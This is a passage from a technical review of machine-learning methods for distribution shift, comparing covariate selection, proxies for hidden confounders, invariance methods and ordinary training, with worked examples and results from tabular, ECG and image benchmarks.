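Here X is a recorded cause of Y, and V is a proxy for the unrecorded cause U. (Zuo and Wang write C1 for U, C2 for X and X for V.) U, X and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Without V, the best prediction of Y is X itself. The error then consists of U and the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. V improves on this because V + X equals U plus noise, which makes the sum a noisy measurement of U. A model that gives V a weight of β predicts X + β(V + X), and its squared error is

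(1 − β)² · Var(U) + β² · Var(noise in V) + 1

With both variances equal to 1, the best β is 0.5 and the error is 1.5.

Now suppose that extra noise with variance w enters V at deployment. The error of the model with V rises to 0.25 + 0.25 · (1 + w) + 1 = 1.5 + w/4, while the error of the model without V stays at 2. Developers should therefore drop V once w exceeds 2. The table compares this shift with two others:

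| Shift at deployment | Error with X only | Error with X and V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 in V | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 in X | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of U rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Noise in X does no harm because it cancels out of V + X. A rise in the mean of U hurts both models, but the model with V corrects for half of the rise. If the mean of U rises by m, the noise threshold for dropping V rises from 2 to 2 + 3m², so V can remain useful even if it also becomes noisier.

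Searching for an invariant predictor doesn't help in this example if the mean of U differs between training environments. Neither X alone nor X with V has a fixed relation to Y, so invariant causal prediction would reject every set of inputs. If the developer then predicted the average outcome instead, the error would be higher in every environment than with X alone.

### Choosing covariates without seeing outcomes

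The developer can't observe the noise in V directly, but can detect it at a new site, before any outcomes are known, by comparing the variances of V and X. The variance of V is normally 2 higher than that of X. Noise in X raises both variances by the same amount and a shift in the mean of U changes neither, so the difference grows only if noise enters V. With a weight of 0.5 and no shift in the mean of U, V is worth dropping once the difference exceeds 4.

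Real developers don't know the formula for their data. The method of Zuo and Wang learns a rule from several training environments instead:

1. Fit one model for each subset of the covariates, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarize the covariates in each environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlation.
3. Measure each model's error in each environment, and train a decision tree that uses the summary to pick the model with the lowest error.
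4. At a new site, compute the summary from unlabeled cases and use the model that the tree picks.

Fitting every subset is impractical with many covariates, so a second version of the method gives each covariate a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the summary.

For each of the three shifts in the table, Zuo and Wang simulated 20 training environments with 100 cases each. The tree's average error in new environments was 2.11, against 2.29 for always using V and 3.38 for never using it. By their formula, choosing perfectly between these two models in every environment would give about 2.09, so the tree achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

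The tree did worse when the training data were poor. With very noisy outcomes and only five cases per training environment, its error was 3.96, against 3.34 for always using V. It was also slightly worse than always using V when the summary contained only the standard deviation of X. When no training environment contained a shift, the tree could not learn when to drop V, and both approaches had an error of 2.42.

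### Choosing covariates or adapting every coefficient

Reducing the weight on V can work better than dropping V, because even a very noisy proxy should get some weight. At w = 4, the error is 2.5 with a weight of 0.5 on V and 2 without V, but lowering the weight to 1/6 would reduce the error to 1.83.

A contextual predictor can make this kind of adjustment. It receives the covariates, the summary of the environment and the products of the two, so every coefficient can change with the environment. Zuo and Wang compared it with their method in the same simulation. The first row has the 20 training environments per shift described above, and each later row changes one thing:

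| Setting | Choosing covariates | Contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| 4 irrelevant covariates added | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 5 irrelevant covariates added | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| 8 irrelevant covariates added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts up to 2.4 instead of 4 | 2.08 | 2.14 |
| Training shifts up to 0.8 | 2.37 | 2.63 |
| No training shifts | 2.42 | 3.45 |

The contextual predictor performed best in the original simulation and when Zuo and Wang varied the number of environments, the number of cases, the noise in the training outcomes or the content of the summary. It was outperformed in two situations. Irrelevant covariates hurt it because it has to learn how each coefficient depends on each part of the summary. With two covariates, the model has 12 coefficients. Adding eight irrelevant covariates raises that to 616, with only 60 training environments from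 which to learn how they should vary. It also did badly when the training shifts were weaker than the test shifts, because it had to extrapolate its coefficients, whereas the tree can only pick an existing model.

The better method therefore depends on the data. A developer with few covariates and a wide range of training environments has reason to let the coefficients adapt. In their tests on real data, too, the contextual predictor had the lower error with only four covariates.

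### Two shifts that look the same

Both methods rely on the covariates to reveal what has shifted, and sometimes they can't. Suppose that the extra noise with variance 4 enters U instead of V. Because V contains U, the variance of V rises from 3 to 7, exactly as it does when the noise enters V directly. The variance of X and its covariance with V stay the same too, and since all the variables are normally distributed, the covariates have the same distribution in both cases. But the two cases call for opposite choices:

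| Where the noise enters | Variance of V | Error with X only | Error with X and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| V | 7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Noise in U makes V more useful for predicting Y, because U now accounts for more of the variation in Y, while noise in V makes V less useful. In a hospital, a blood marker might vary more than before because patients differ more in how ill they are, or because the laboratory has become less precise. No method can tell which has happened from unlabeled measurements of these covariates, however many it has. A shift of 2 in the mean of U or of V creates the same problem and happens to give the same four errors.

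Zuo and Wang also prove when this problem doesn't arise. In a linear model, the means and covariances of the covariates are enough to identify the best subset if any two interventions that change those means and covariances in the same way also have the same effect on the mean of Y and on its covariance with the covariates. Interventions on recorded variables meet this condition because they change the recorded variable itself. The condition can fail only if an unrecorded cause shifts, because that cause can be observed only through its proxies.

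When Zuo and Wang simulated the two pairs of shifts, their method chose V equally often under both shifts in a pair, so its error fell between those of the two fixed models. The contextual predictor has the same limit. To tell the shifts in a pair apart, a developer needs either to know which of them can happen or to have outcomes for some of the new cases. In the table's example, the developer could quickly tell from outcomes whether the model without V has an error of 6 or of 2.

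### A slope with the wrong sign

In the example above, U and X are unrelated. Reddy and colleagues study an unrecorded U that affects both X and Y, and they call a change in its distribution a hidden confounding shift. One of their simulations uses these equations:

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

The mean of U is −2 or 2 in the training environments and 0 or 4 in the test environments. Assume for illustration that U and both noise terms each have a variance of 1 within each environment. Y then rises with X within each environment, at a slope of 0.45. But the training environment with the higher average X also has a much higher average U, and so a much lower average Y. A regression on the pooled training data therefore has a slope of −1.07.

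This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues show it in a regression example of their own, where IRM, V-REx and a method that trains for the worst group also learned the wrong direction. They then tried two remedies. One was to give the model summary statistics of X in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles. The other was to add proxies for U. The table gives the squared errors that follow from the equations above:

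| Inputs | Mean of U is 0 | Mean of U is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| X and 20 weak proxies, each 0.1U + noise | 6.5 | 17.2 |
| X and one strong proxy, U + noise | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| X and the environment's average X | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| X and U | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average X helps because it reveals the average U. With it, the regression recovers the slope of 0.45 and shifts its predictions up or down for each environment. This works even at a mean of 4, well outside the training range, because the true relation is linear. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the error also fell as they added proxies or made a single proxy less noisy. In their regression example, a proxy improved on the summary statistics.

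They repeated the comparison with nonlinear relationships, using a neural network and boosted decision trees. Summary statistics of X again helped, and proxies helped most. The models performed better when the test values of U overlapped with the training values, which is unsurprising because flexible models have no straight line to extrapolate beyond the training range.

The average X is also ambiguous in the way Zuo and Wang describe. Suppose U does not change, but a new device adds 0.6 to every recorded X. The regression would estimate that the mean of U had risen by 2 and lower every prediction by 3.4, even though the outcomes had not changed.

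### Do environment-specific relations beat invariant ones?

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Reddy and colleagues conclude from this problem that generalization requires learning relationships specific to each environment, not only invariant ones, and they say they prove it. Their argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. They call I(Y; Ŷ), the mutual information between the outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ, predictive information.

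Let Φ be the features that a model computes from X, and let E be the environment. The decomposition is

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − ½ I(Φ; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(Φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| I(Φ; Y given E) | Conditional informativeness | How well the features predict the outcome within environments |
| I(Φ; E given Y) | Variation | How much the features differ between environments for the same outcome |
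| I(Y; E) | Label shift | How much the outcome rate differs |
| I(Φ; E) | Feature shift | How much the features differ overall |
| I(Y; E given Φ) | Concept shift | How much the outcome differs for the same features |
| I(Φ; Y given Ŷ) | Residual | What the features reveal about the outcome that the prediction leaves out |

This formula is correct. The prediction depends only on the features, so I(Y; Ŷ) equals I(Φ; Y) minus the residual. The chain rule for mutual information then gives two ways to write I(Φ; Y):

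I(Φ; Y) = I(Φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ)

I(Φ; Y) = I(Φ; Y | E) + I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y)

Averaging the two produces the decomposition.

The next step is to simplify it for the case where U affects both X and Y. If X causes Y, Reddy and colleagues argue from the graph that variation is at least as large as feature shift, and that label shift is at least as large as concept shift. If Y causes X, they reverse both inequalities. In either case they conclude that the four middle terms cancel:

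I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

If this were true, only performance within environments would matter. The slides for the conference talk *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, present both the inequalities and this formula as a theorem.

The step is invalid. The two chain-rule equations imply that label shift minus concept shift always equals feature shift minus variation. If X causes Y, one inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the other requires it to be at most zero, so both can hold only if it is exactly zero, which the graph doesn't guarantee. The argument for the inequalities relies on the fact that conditioning on a variable opens or blocks a path, but opening one path doesn't determine whether the total information rises or falls, because several paths connect E and Y.

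The simplified formula fails, for example, when E, U, X and Y all equal the result of the same fair coin flip. X then predicts Y perfectly, so the predictive information is 1 bit. But Y never varies within an environment, so the formula gives 0 bits.

The error can be large in less extreme cases too. Suppose U matches E in 90% of cases, X matches U in 90% of cases, and Y copies either X or U with equal probability. A model that predicts Y = X then has 0.71 bits of predictive information, but the simplified formula gives 0.39. The slides describe U as continuous, but the proof still fails because the sign of a continuous U could serve as the coin.

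Reddy and colleagues' result about proxies has a similar gap. They state that adding an informative proxy always reduces concept shift. But suppose U consists of two coin flips that match in 60% of cases. Y equals one flip, V equals the other, and E records whether they match. If X is uninformative, concept shift is zero without V, because Y has the same distribution in both environments. Adding V raises it to 0.97 bits, because Y equals V in one environment and the opposite of V in the other.

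The regression example doesn't depend on these proofs, and it supports a narrower claim. If U shifts and no fixed relation between X and Y predicts well, a model that uses information about the environment can do much better than one that doesn't. But the model also needs that information about the new environment. In the example of cows and camels from two countries, a model tuned to each country would still rely on the background, and it would fail in a third country where the background's link to the animal was reversed.

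Predictive information also isn't the same as accuracy. Reddy and colleagues point out that a classifier that is always wrong has the maximum predictive information, because its predictions determine the outcome perfectly. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a second 2026 conference paper by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, uses the simplified formula as background for an analysis of boosting, which combines many weak models. Any step in that analysis that relies on the formula has the same gap.

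### Inferring the confounder from a proxy

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, try to reconstruct U. They assume that U divides cases into a few hidden groups whose shares change between training and deployment, and that the relations between X, Y and the proxy V stay the same within each group. Only the training data need to contain V.

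Their method first trains a network to estimate which group each case belongs to. It does so by predicting the proxy from the input in two stages:

P_s(v | x) = Σ_u P(v | u) · P_s(u | x)

The network gives P_s(u | x), and a table of probabilities gives P(v | u). Many combinations of network and table can predict V equally well, so Prashant and colleagues add a penalty that favors the table with the least extreme probabilities. They prove that this selects the true table if each group has some inputs that could only come from that group.

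The second stage trains a mixture of experts, a model with a separate predictor, or expert, for each hidden group. The experts share every network layer except the last, and the estimated group probabilities determine the weight given to each expert.

At deployment, only these probabilities need to change. The method estimates the new group shares P_t(u) from unlabeled inputs and reweights the probabilities:

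P_t(u | x) ∝ P_s(u | x) · P_t(u) / P_s(u)

In the screening example, suppose nobody recorded age, but the developer had somehow worked out that 60% of old patients and 17% of young patients test positive. At the clinic, 51.4% of all patients test positive, so 80% of the clinic's patients must be old, compared with 20% at the hospital. Reweighting with these shares corrects the estimated risk after a positive result from 60% to 73%.

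Working out the rates for each age group is the hard part. For the proxy to make it possible, Prashant and colleagues need several conditions:

- Every hidden group at deployment must also occur in the training data. Otherwise there is no expert for it.
- The proxy must distinguish all the groups, so it needs at least as many values as there are groups. A yes-or-no proxy such as retirement can't separate three age groups.
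- The proxy and the input must be related only through U. Among patients of the same age group, for example, retirement must have no link to the test result.
- For each group, some input must make membership more likely than not. The highest such probability must be at least η, where η is above one half.

The screening test fails the last condition, because only 47% of the hospital's patients with a positive result are old. The condition is easier to meet if the input has many features. Prashant and colleagues prove that η approaches 1 as the number of features grows, if each new feature adds enough information about the group. Their bound on the error in the group probabilities is proportional to (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This ratio is 0.01 for η = 0.99 and 0.125 for η = 0.9, but it is 2 for η = 0.6, where the bound is unlikely to be useful.

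If a developer has no proxy, several unlabeled datasets with different group shares can replace it, as long as one further dataset has labels. With either the proxy or these datasets, a change in how U affects X would cause errors in the method's predictions, just as a new device causes errors in a regression that uses the average X. Noise in the proxy at deployment doesn't affect the predictions, because the method uses the proxy only in training.

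Reddy and colleagues criticize the requirements for overlap in U and a discrete proxy. Their linear regression worked without either, but only because the same straight line still fit at the new values of U.

Prashant and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with three hidden groups, which made up 15%, 35% and 50% of the training data and 70%, 20% and 10% of the test data. Accuracy was 89.6% with the full method and 87.0% without the penalty on the table. Ordinary training reached 48.4%, and the best alternative, V-REx, reached 52.3%. The gap is wide partly because the researchers gave the groups very different relations between X and Y, so no single predictor could work well for all of them. IRM, V-REx and the worst-group method each had to produce one predictor for all groups, even though they received the true groups during training.

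The researchers also used US census data with constructed shifts. In the three tasks with a proxy, they hid one variable and changed the share of its minority group from 5% in training to 95% in the test. In the two tasks with several datasets, they changed the mix of states:

| Task | Hidden variable | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
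| Public health insurance | Age | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address as last year | State | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The mixture of experts had the highest accuracy in all five. But the researchers generated the proxy themselves for commuting, where the gain was largest, and for health insurance. Only employment had a proxy from the census, which combined public insurance coverage and independent living, and there the method beat V-REx by less than one percentage point. Public insurance also depends on income, which is related to education, one of the inputs. The proxy and education are therefore probably related for reasons other than disability, which would violate the third condition.

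## Do the simulated findings hold on real data?

Blaas and colleagues also tested their advice on real data: the 21,837 ten-second ECG recordings from 18,885 patients in PTB-XL. They trained a neural network to detect four kinds of abnormality: heart attacks, conduction disturbances, hypertrophy, and changes in the part of the trace that shows the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. One version of the network received only the ECG, and another also received the patient's age.

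About a quarter of the recordings in the original test set came from people over 74. To imitate a clinic with older patients, the researchers drew samples from this set, raising that share in steps to 90%. They trained each version 100 times and averaged its performance over 10,000 samples at each step.

They also checked that the shift belonged to the causal family. Within each of four age bands (under 50, 50 to 63, 63 to 74, and over 74), they measured the share of recordings with each diagnosis. These shares stayed roughly constant as the age mix changed, as expected, because drawing more recordings from one age band can't systematically change the disease rate within it. The experiment therefore tests the advice on real ECGs when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold between two real clinics.

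Performance generally fell as the patients got older, whether or not the network was given age as an input. The one exception was the AUC for conduction disturbances. Adding age produced small, inconsistent gains, mainly for heart attacks and conduction disturbances, and did not lower the AUC on either the original or the shifted test sets. Blaas and colleagues conclude that PTB-XL resembles their second simulated scenario, in which every predictor did about equally well.

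### Why did age add so little?

Age would be redundant if it could be predicted exactly from the ECG, but the researchers' model for doing this explained at most 64% of the variance in age. The standard deviation of its errors was therefore at least 60% of the standard deviation of age.

Blaas and colleagues suggest instead that disease affects the ECG much more strongly than age affects disease. They also acknowledge that the network may not have learned to use age correctly.

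Another reason may lie in the disease rates. For hypertrophy, the accuracy of a trivial baseline fell from 88% to 84% as the share of older patients rose. If this baseline always predicts "no", the rate of hypertrophy rose only from 12% to 16%, multiplying the odds by 1.4. In the earlier screening example, the disease rate rose from 18% to 42%, multiplying the odds by 3.3. The drastic change in age therefore changed the rate of hypertrophy only mildly, and the ECG already conveyed part of that change.

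The researchers could not measure the robustness gap because only about 3,500 training recordings would have been available for a shifted distribution, too few to train an oracle. We therefore can't tell how much of the decline came from the shift and how much from older patients being harder to diagnose. The researchers don't report calibration here or in their simulations, so the model without age might still have underestimated older patients' risks.

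### Do causes predict better than all the available data?

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the broader idea that a model restricted to the causes of an outcome should work better in new environments. It used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had natural environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes data.

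For each task, they sorted the features using published research and expert advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set, the "arguably causal" features, also included plausible causes and features that may be both cause and effect. For diabetes, education and former smoking were causal, obesity was arguably causal, and high blood pressure was an effect. The causal sets were often very small:

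| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which a developer could also do. The main results were:

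| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less between environments with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell about equally with all features and with arguably causal ones | 15 of 16 |
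| Adding effects of the outcome to the causes raised accuracy in new environments | 5 of 5 |

The effects added useful information to the causes, which is surprising because they predicted poorly on their own. In familiar environments, they did no better than a constant guess in any of the five tasks, and in new environments they did extremely badly in two of them.

Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, V-REx and three similar methods. None of these methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified possible causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers ran it.

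Nastl and Hardt might have misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models as a check. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. The full set lost to some subsets only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets lacked the feature for the skill being tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't favor causal selection either.

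Accuracy does not separate good models from poor ones well on some of these tasks. In the diabetes data, always predicting the same outcome came within about a percentage point of the best model's accuracy in the new environment. But the conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

### Why might using everything work?

Nastl and Hardt don't think their results refute causal theory. The theory assumes that the data contain all direct causes of the outcome, and four features can hardly include all the causes of diabetes. When causes are missing, other features can act as proxies for them. In theory, causal features also protect against arbitrarily large shifts, and in Nastl and Hardt's simulations they gave the best accuracy in new environments only when the shift was strong.

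As another explanation, they argue that if every environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, because P(Y | X) then stays fixed, but not if the weights also depend on the outcome. In the cow example, the source and target distributions contain the same combinations of animal and background with different weights, yet their best classifiers predict opposite labels from the same background.

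The study supports including a recorded covariate by default. It provides less evidence about covariates that a developer has specific reason to distrust, because Nastl and Hardt did not select tasks in which a particular link was known to break.

### Further tests on tabular data

Reddy and colleagues used eight of the same datasets and the same sorting of features. The table gives average accuracy in percent. XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees, and Group DRO trains a model to do well on the worst group:

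| Method | Familiar environments, all features | New environments, causal | New environments, arguably causal | New environments, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Standard neural network | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

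Most of the benefit came from adding plausible causes. Adding the remaining features changed accuracy by less than two points, and lowered it for three of the five methods. The results are therefore strong evidence against using only a very strict choice of causes, but only weak evidence for using all features.

In new environments, IRM was 12 points less accurate than XGBoost and 8 points less accurate than the standard neural network. The neural network is the closer comparison because IRM's penalty requires a model trained by gradient descent. Both gaps are averages over five random choices of settings, which may put IRM at a disadvantage because it depends heavily on its penalty weight. The averages may cover all eight datasets or only the six with several training environments, since the paper gives both numbers.

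Reddy and colleagues attribute ERM's success to hidden confounding, and cite measurements of several kinds of shift in these datasets as evidence. But the measurements are inconsistent. By the chain rule in the previous section, feature shift plus concept shift should equal label shift plus variation. For hospital readmission, the first sum is 2.13 and the second is 0.18. Seven of the eight concept shift values are also close to 2, although concept shift can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. Hidden confounding may still be common in such data, but these measurements don't establish it.

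Zuo and Wang tested their method for choosing covariates on two datasets. The first contains 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Each of 730 days was an environment, and the task was to predict a transformed rental count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. In the second, 51 environments (US states and Puerto Rico) supplied census records for predicting the logarithm of income. The table gives mean squared errors:

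| Method | Bike rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with all covariates | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| Choosing covariates for each environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bike data, invariant causal prediction found no stable set of covariates and always predicted the average. Its error was 35% higher than ordinary least squares. Compared with least squares, choosing covariates reduced error by 4%, and letting every coefficient adapt reduced it by 13%. Both adaptive methods used summaries of a whole day's weather, so a live forecast for the morning would need a weather forecast for the rest of the day.

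On the income data, both adaptive methods improved on least squares by only about 0.5%, which is small compared with the variation between groups of states. Both methods used a learned summary of each state. When Zuo and Wang replaced it with a fixed summary, the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.18, mostly because of Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the training range. The predictor's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the method that chooses covariates and 0.78 for least squares. Adapting to a new environment can therefore be much riskier than using one fixed model.

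### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

ERM has also done well on images. Nastl and Hardt cite a 2020 study in which no method designed for new environments systematically beat ERM. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the source distribution are also more accurate on the target, a pattern called accuracy on the line. One interpretation is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

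*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pattern reflects the choice of benchmarks. As with Li's simple classifier, a shortcut lowers accuracy only if it becomes less reliable than the stable clue. In the cow example, body shape is right 80% of the time. If the background matched the animal in 85% of a benchmark's images, there would be a distribution shift, but the model that relies on the background would still score higher. That model would score lower, despite its higher accuracy in training, only if the match fell below 80%.

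Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They audited leading benchmark datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and also found shortcuts in a collection of online comments.

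Stanford HAI illustrates the danger with a 2019 study of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube may do well at any hospital whose X-rays show treated patients, but miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

Averages can hide such failures. When the background matches the label in 85% of images, the model that follows the background has the higher overall accuracy, but it is wrong on every image with a misleading background, while the model that follows body shape is right on 80% of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate in training did worse. Some of these groups contained over half of the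 test set. In one of their examples, which uses wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, daylight acts as a shortcut and overall accuracy at a new location conceals many systematic errors. Because the method searches for groups that show this pattern, their sizes don't indicate how often a randomly chosen deployment would be harmed.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) had already reported cases where models that did better on the training distribution did worse on data from a different one, and argued that earlier studies missed such cases because of their methods. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that several popular benchmarks don't reverse the shortcut correlations between training and test data. For example, the test images in one satellite dataset are several years newer than the training images, but their selection does not undo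 the correlations in the training data.

Reversing the shortcut makes ERM fail, but other methods often fail too. On Colored MNIST, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ERM and the standard alternatives scored at most 10.5% when the link between color and label reversed, although 75% was possible. The paper's own method reached 69.7%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that domain generalization methods clearly beat ERM only when an artificial shortcut was extremely strong and reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the shortcut. Better benchmarks would therefore reveal ERM's weakness but might not show that invariance fixes it.

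### What evidence would decide?

Both sides can accept that a shortcut does harm once it becomes less reliable than the other evidence, but they disagree about how often this happens in real deployments. One side argues that a shortcut's link to the outcome rarely weakens enough to make a useful feature harmful, so developers should usually train on all available features. The other argues that such changes matter in practice and that current benchmarks miss them.

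Choosing only benchmarks without accuracy on the line selects cases in which ordinary training is likely to fail. Researchers can use such benchmarks to compare remedies, but not to estimate how often the remedies are needed. Existing collections, such as the one Nastl and Hardt used, may have the opposite bias if they contain few abrupt changes.

A decisive study would choose deployments before anyone had seen how the models performed, such as those at every hospital that adopts a certain model in a given year. Researchers would measure how the link between the covariate and the outcome changed at each site, and refit the model on local data to estimate the robustness gap. They would also compare ERM with balancing and invariance training, using source data to choose all settings and reporting results for each combination of covariate and outcome.

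If ERM stayed close to the refitted model even at the sites where links changed most, that would support the first reading. If ERM fell well behind at those sites and another method did not, that would support the second. The number of sites where this happened would show how common the problem is.

Some natural changes could provide early tests. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest events such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting deaths across a change in a hospital's information system, and predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals, where the effect of hospital treatment on the training data would matter.

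Some relevant evidence comes from intensive care. *DISCERN* (2026) cites work in which models predicting death used hospital-specific features as shortcuts, and tests on internal data overestimated performance elsewhere. It also cites a study in which anchor regression helped models transfer across nine databases. The method made no difference on the bike data, so its benefit may depend on the field. *DISCERN* reports that the best way to adapt sepsis models depended on the target data.

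### Medical images and large pretrained models

Recent work on medical images documents shortcuts more thoroughly than it compares ways to address them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that several types of network performed worse when they were moved between institutions. Differences in patients, equipment and image processing can all contribute to this decline, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single covariate.

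*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its chest X-ray experiment removed half of the images of women with the disease from both the training and the test data, so it didn't test a new deployment shift. Sharma tested models pretrained on up to 1.6 million retinal images, but did not move any of them to a new hospital. Rebalancing had strong effects in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, but the researchers had constructed and reversed the links themselves.

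Choosing a corrected model can also be hard. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that on one image dataset, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test data, though the model with the best validation score also did best on the test data. When automatically generated shortcut labels replaced the true ones, validation scores no longer usefully predicted test performance.

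Large pretrained models raise another problem, because their training data may already include the supposedly new environment. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns of this for models trained on images from across the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that standard benchmarks are too easy for CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and suggests that this is because CLIP's training data already includes the test environments. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) asks whether recent gains come from better training methods or from stronger pretrained models.

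Few studies have tested remedies directly on such models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven on language models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and none closed an 8.4-point gap in accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Most of the evidence on handling a recorded covariate still comes from linear models, tree ensembles and fairly small neural networks.

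## How can one tell which kind of shift to expect?

A developer can't tell from the source data how the target will differ, so they need evidence from elsewhere. A good start is records from the new site that contain the covariate V and the outcome Y. These records don't need to contain the input X, so a clinic's existing diagnosis records may be enough.

### Counting outcomes at the new site

Blaas and colleagues suggest a check by counting, which they used for age in PTB-XL: work out how common the outcome is at each value of V, and compare the source with the target. Comparing the overall rate too separates the two families of shift, as two earlier examples show:

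| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: risk among the young | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Screening: risk among the old | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Screening: overall risk | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Background: share of cows on grass | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Background: share of cows on sand | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Background: overall share of cows | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the screening example, the developer should include age as a model input because P(Y | V) stays fixed while P(Y) changes. In the background example, P(Y | V) changes while P(Y) stays fixed, so the developer should train the model to ignore the background.

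The guarantee for a model with V requires only that P(Y | V) and P(X | Y, V) stay the same, so the developer doesn't have to prove that V causes Y. Causal knowledge still matters, because it gives a reason to expect these distributions to stay the same at the next site.

If both P(Y | V) and P(Y) change, neither guarantee holds. The counts can then help repair the model, because they supply P_t(y | v), which Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's correction otherwise has to estimate from unlabeled cases. For a camel-like shape on grass, the correction divides the odds of a cow by 81, which lowers the estimated probability from 69% to the correct value of under 3%.

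Small samples make the comparison unreliable. Among 100 patients at the clinic, about 80 would be old. If their true risk were 50%, the estimate would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points and could come out as 40% or 60%. A developer who finds no significant difference in such a sample can't conclude that the risk is unchanged.

Sometimes a clinic knows only its age mix and its overall disease rate. If the risk at each age were the same as at the hospital, the overall rate would be 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 42%. A very different rate would rule out a purely causal shift. But a rate of 42% could also arise without one, if a higher risk in one age group offset a lower risk in the other.

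### Why the input is harder to check

Both guarantees, and the correction, also require P(X | Y, V) to stay fixed. To check this, the developer needs target cases with all three variables, and has to compare their inputs with the training inputs for each combination of outcome and covariate. In the screening example, only two of the 100 clinic patients would be young and ill, too few to tell whether the test still detects 80% of such cases. ECGs and images are even harder to compare because each contains thousands of numbers. Developers can compare summaries, such as a network's features, but a summary may omit the part that changed.

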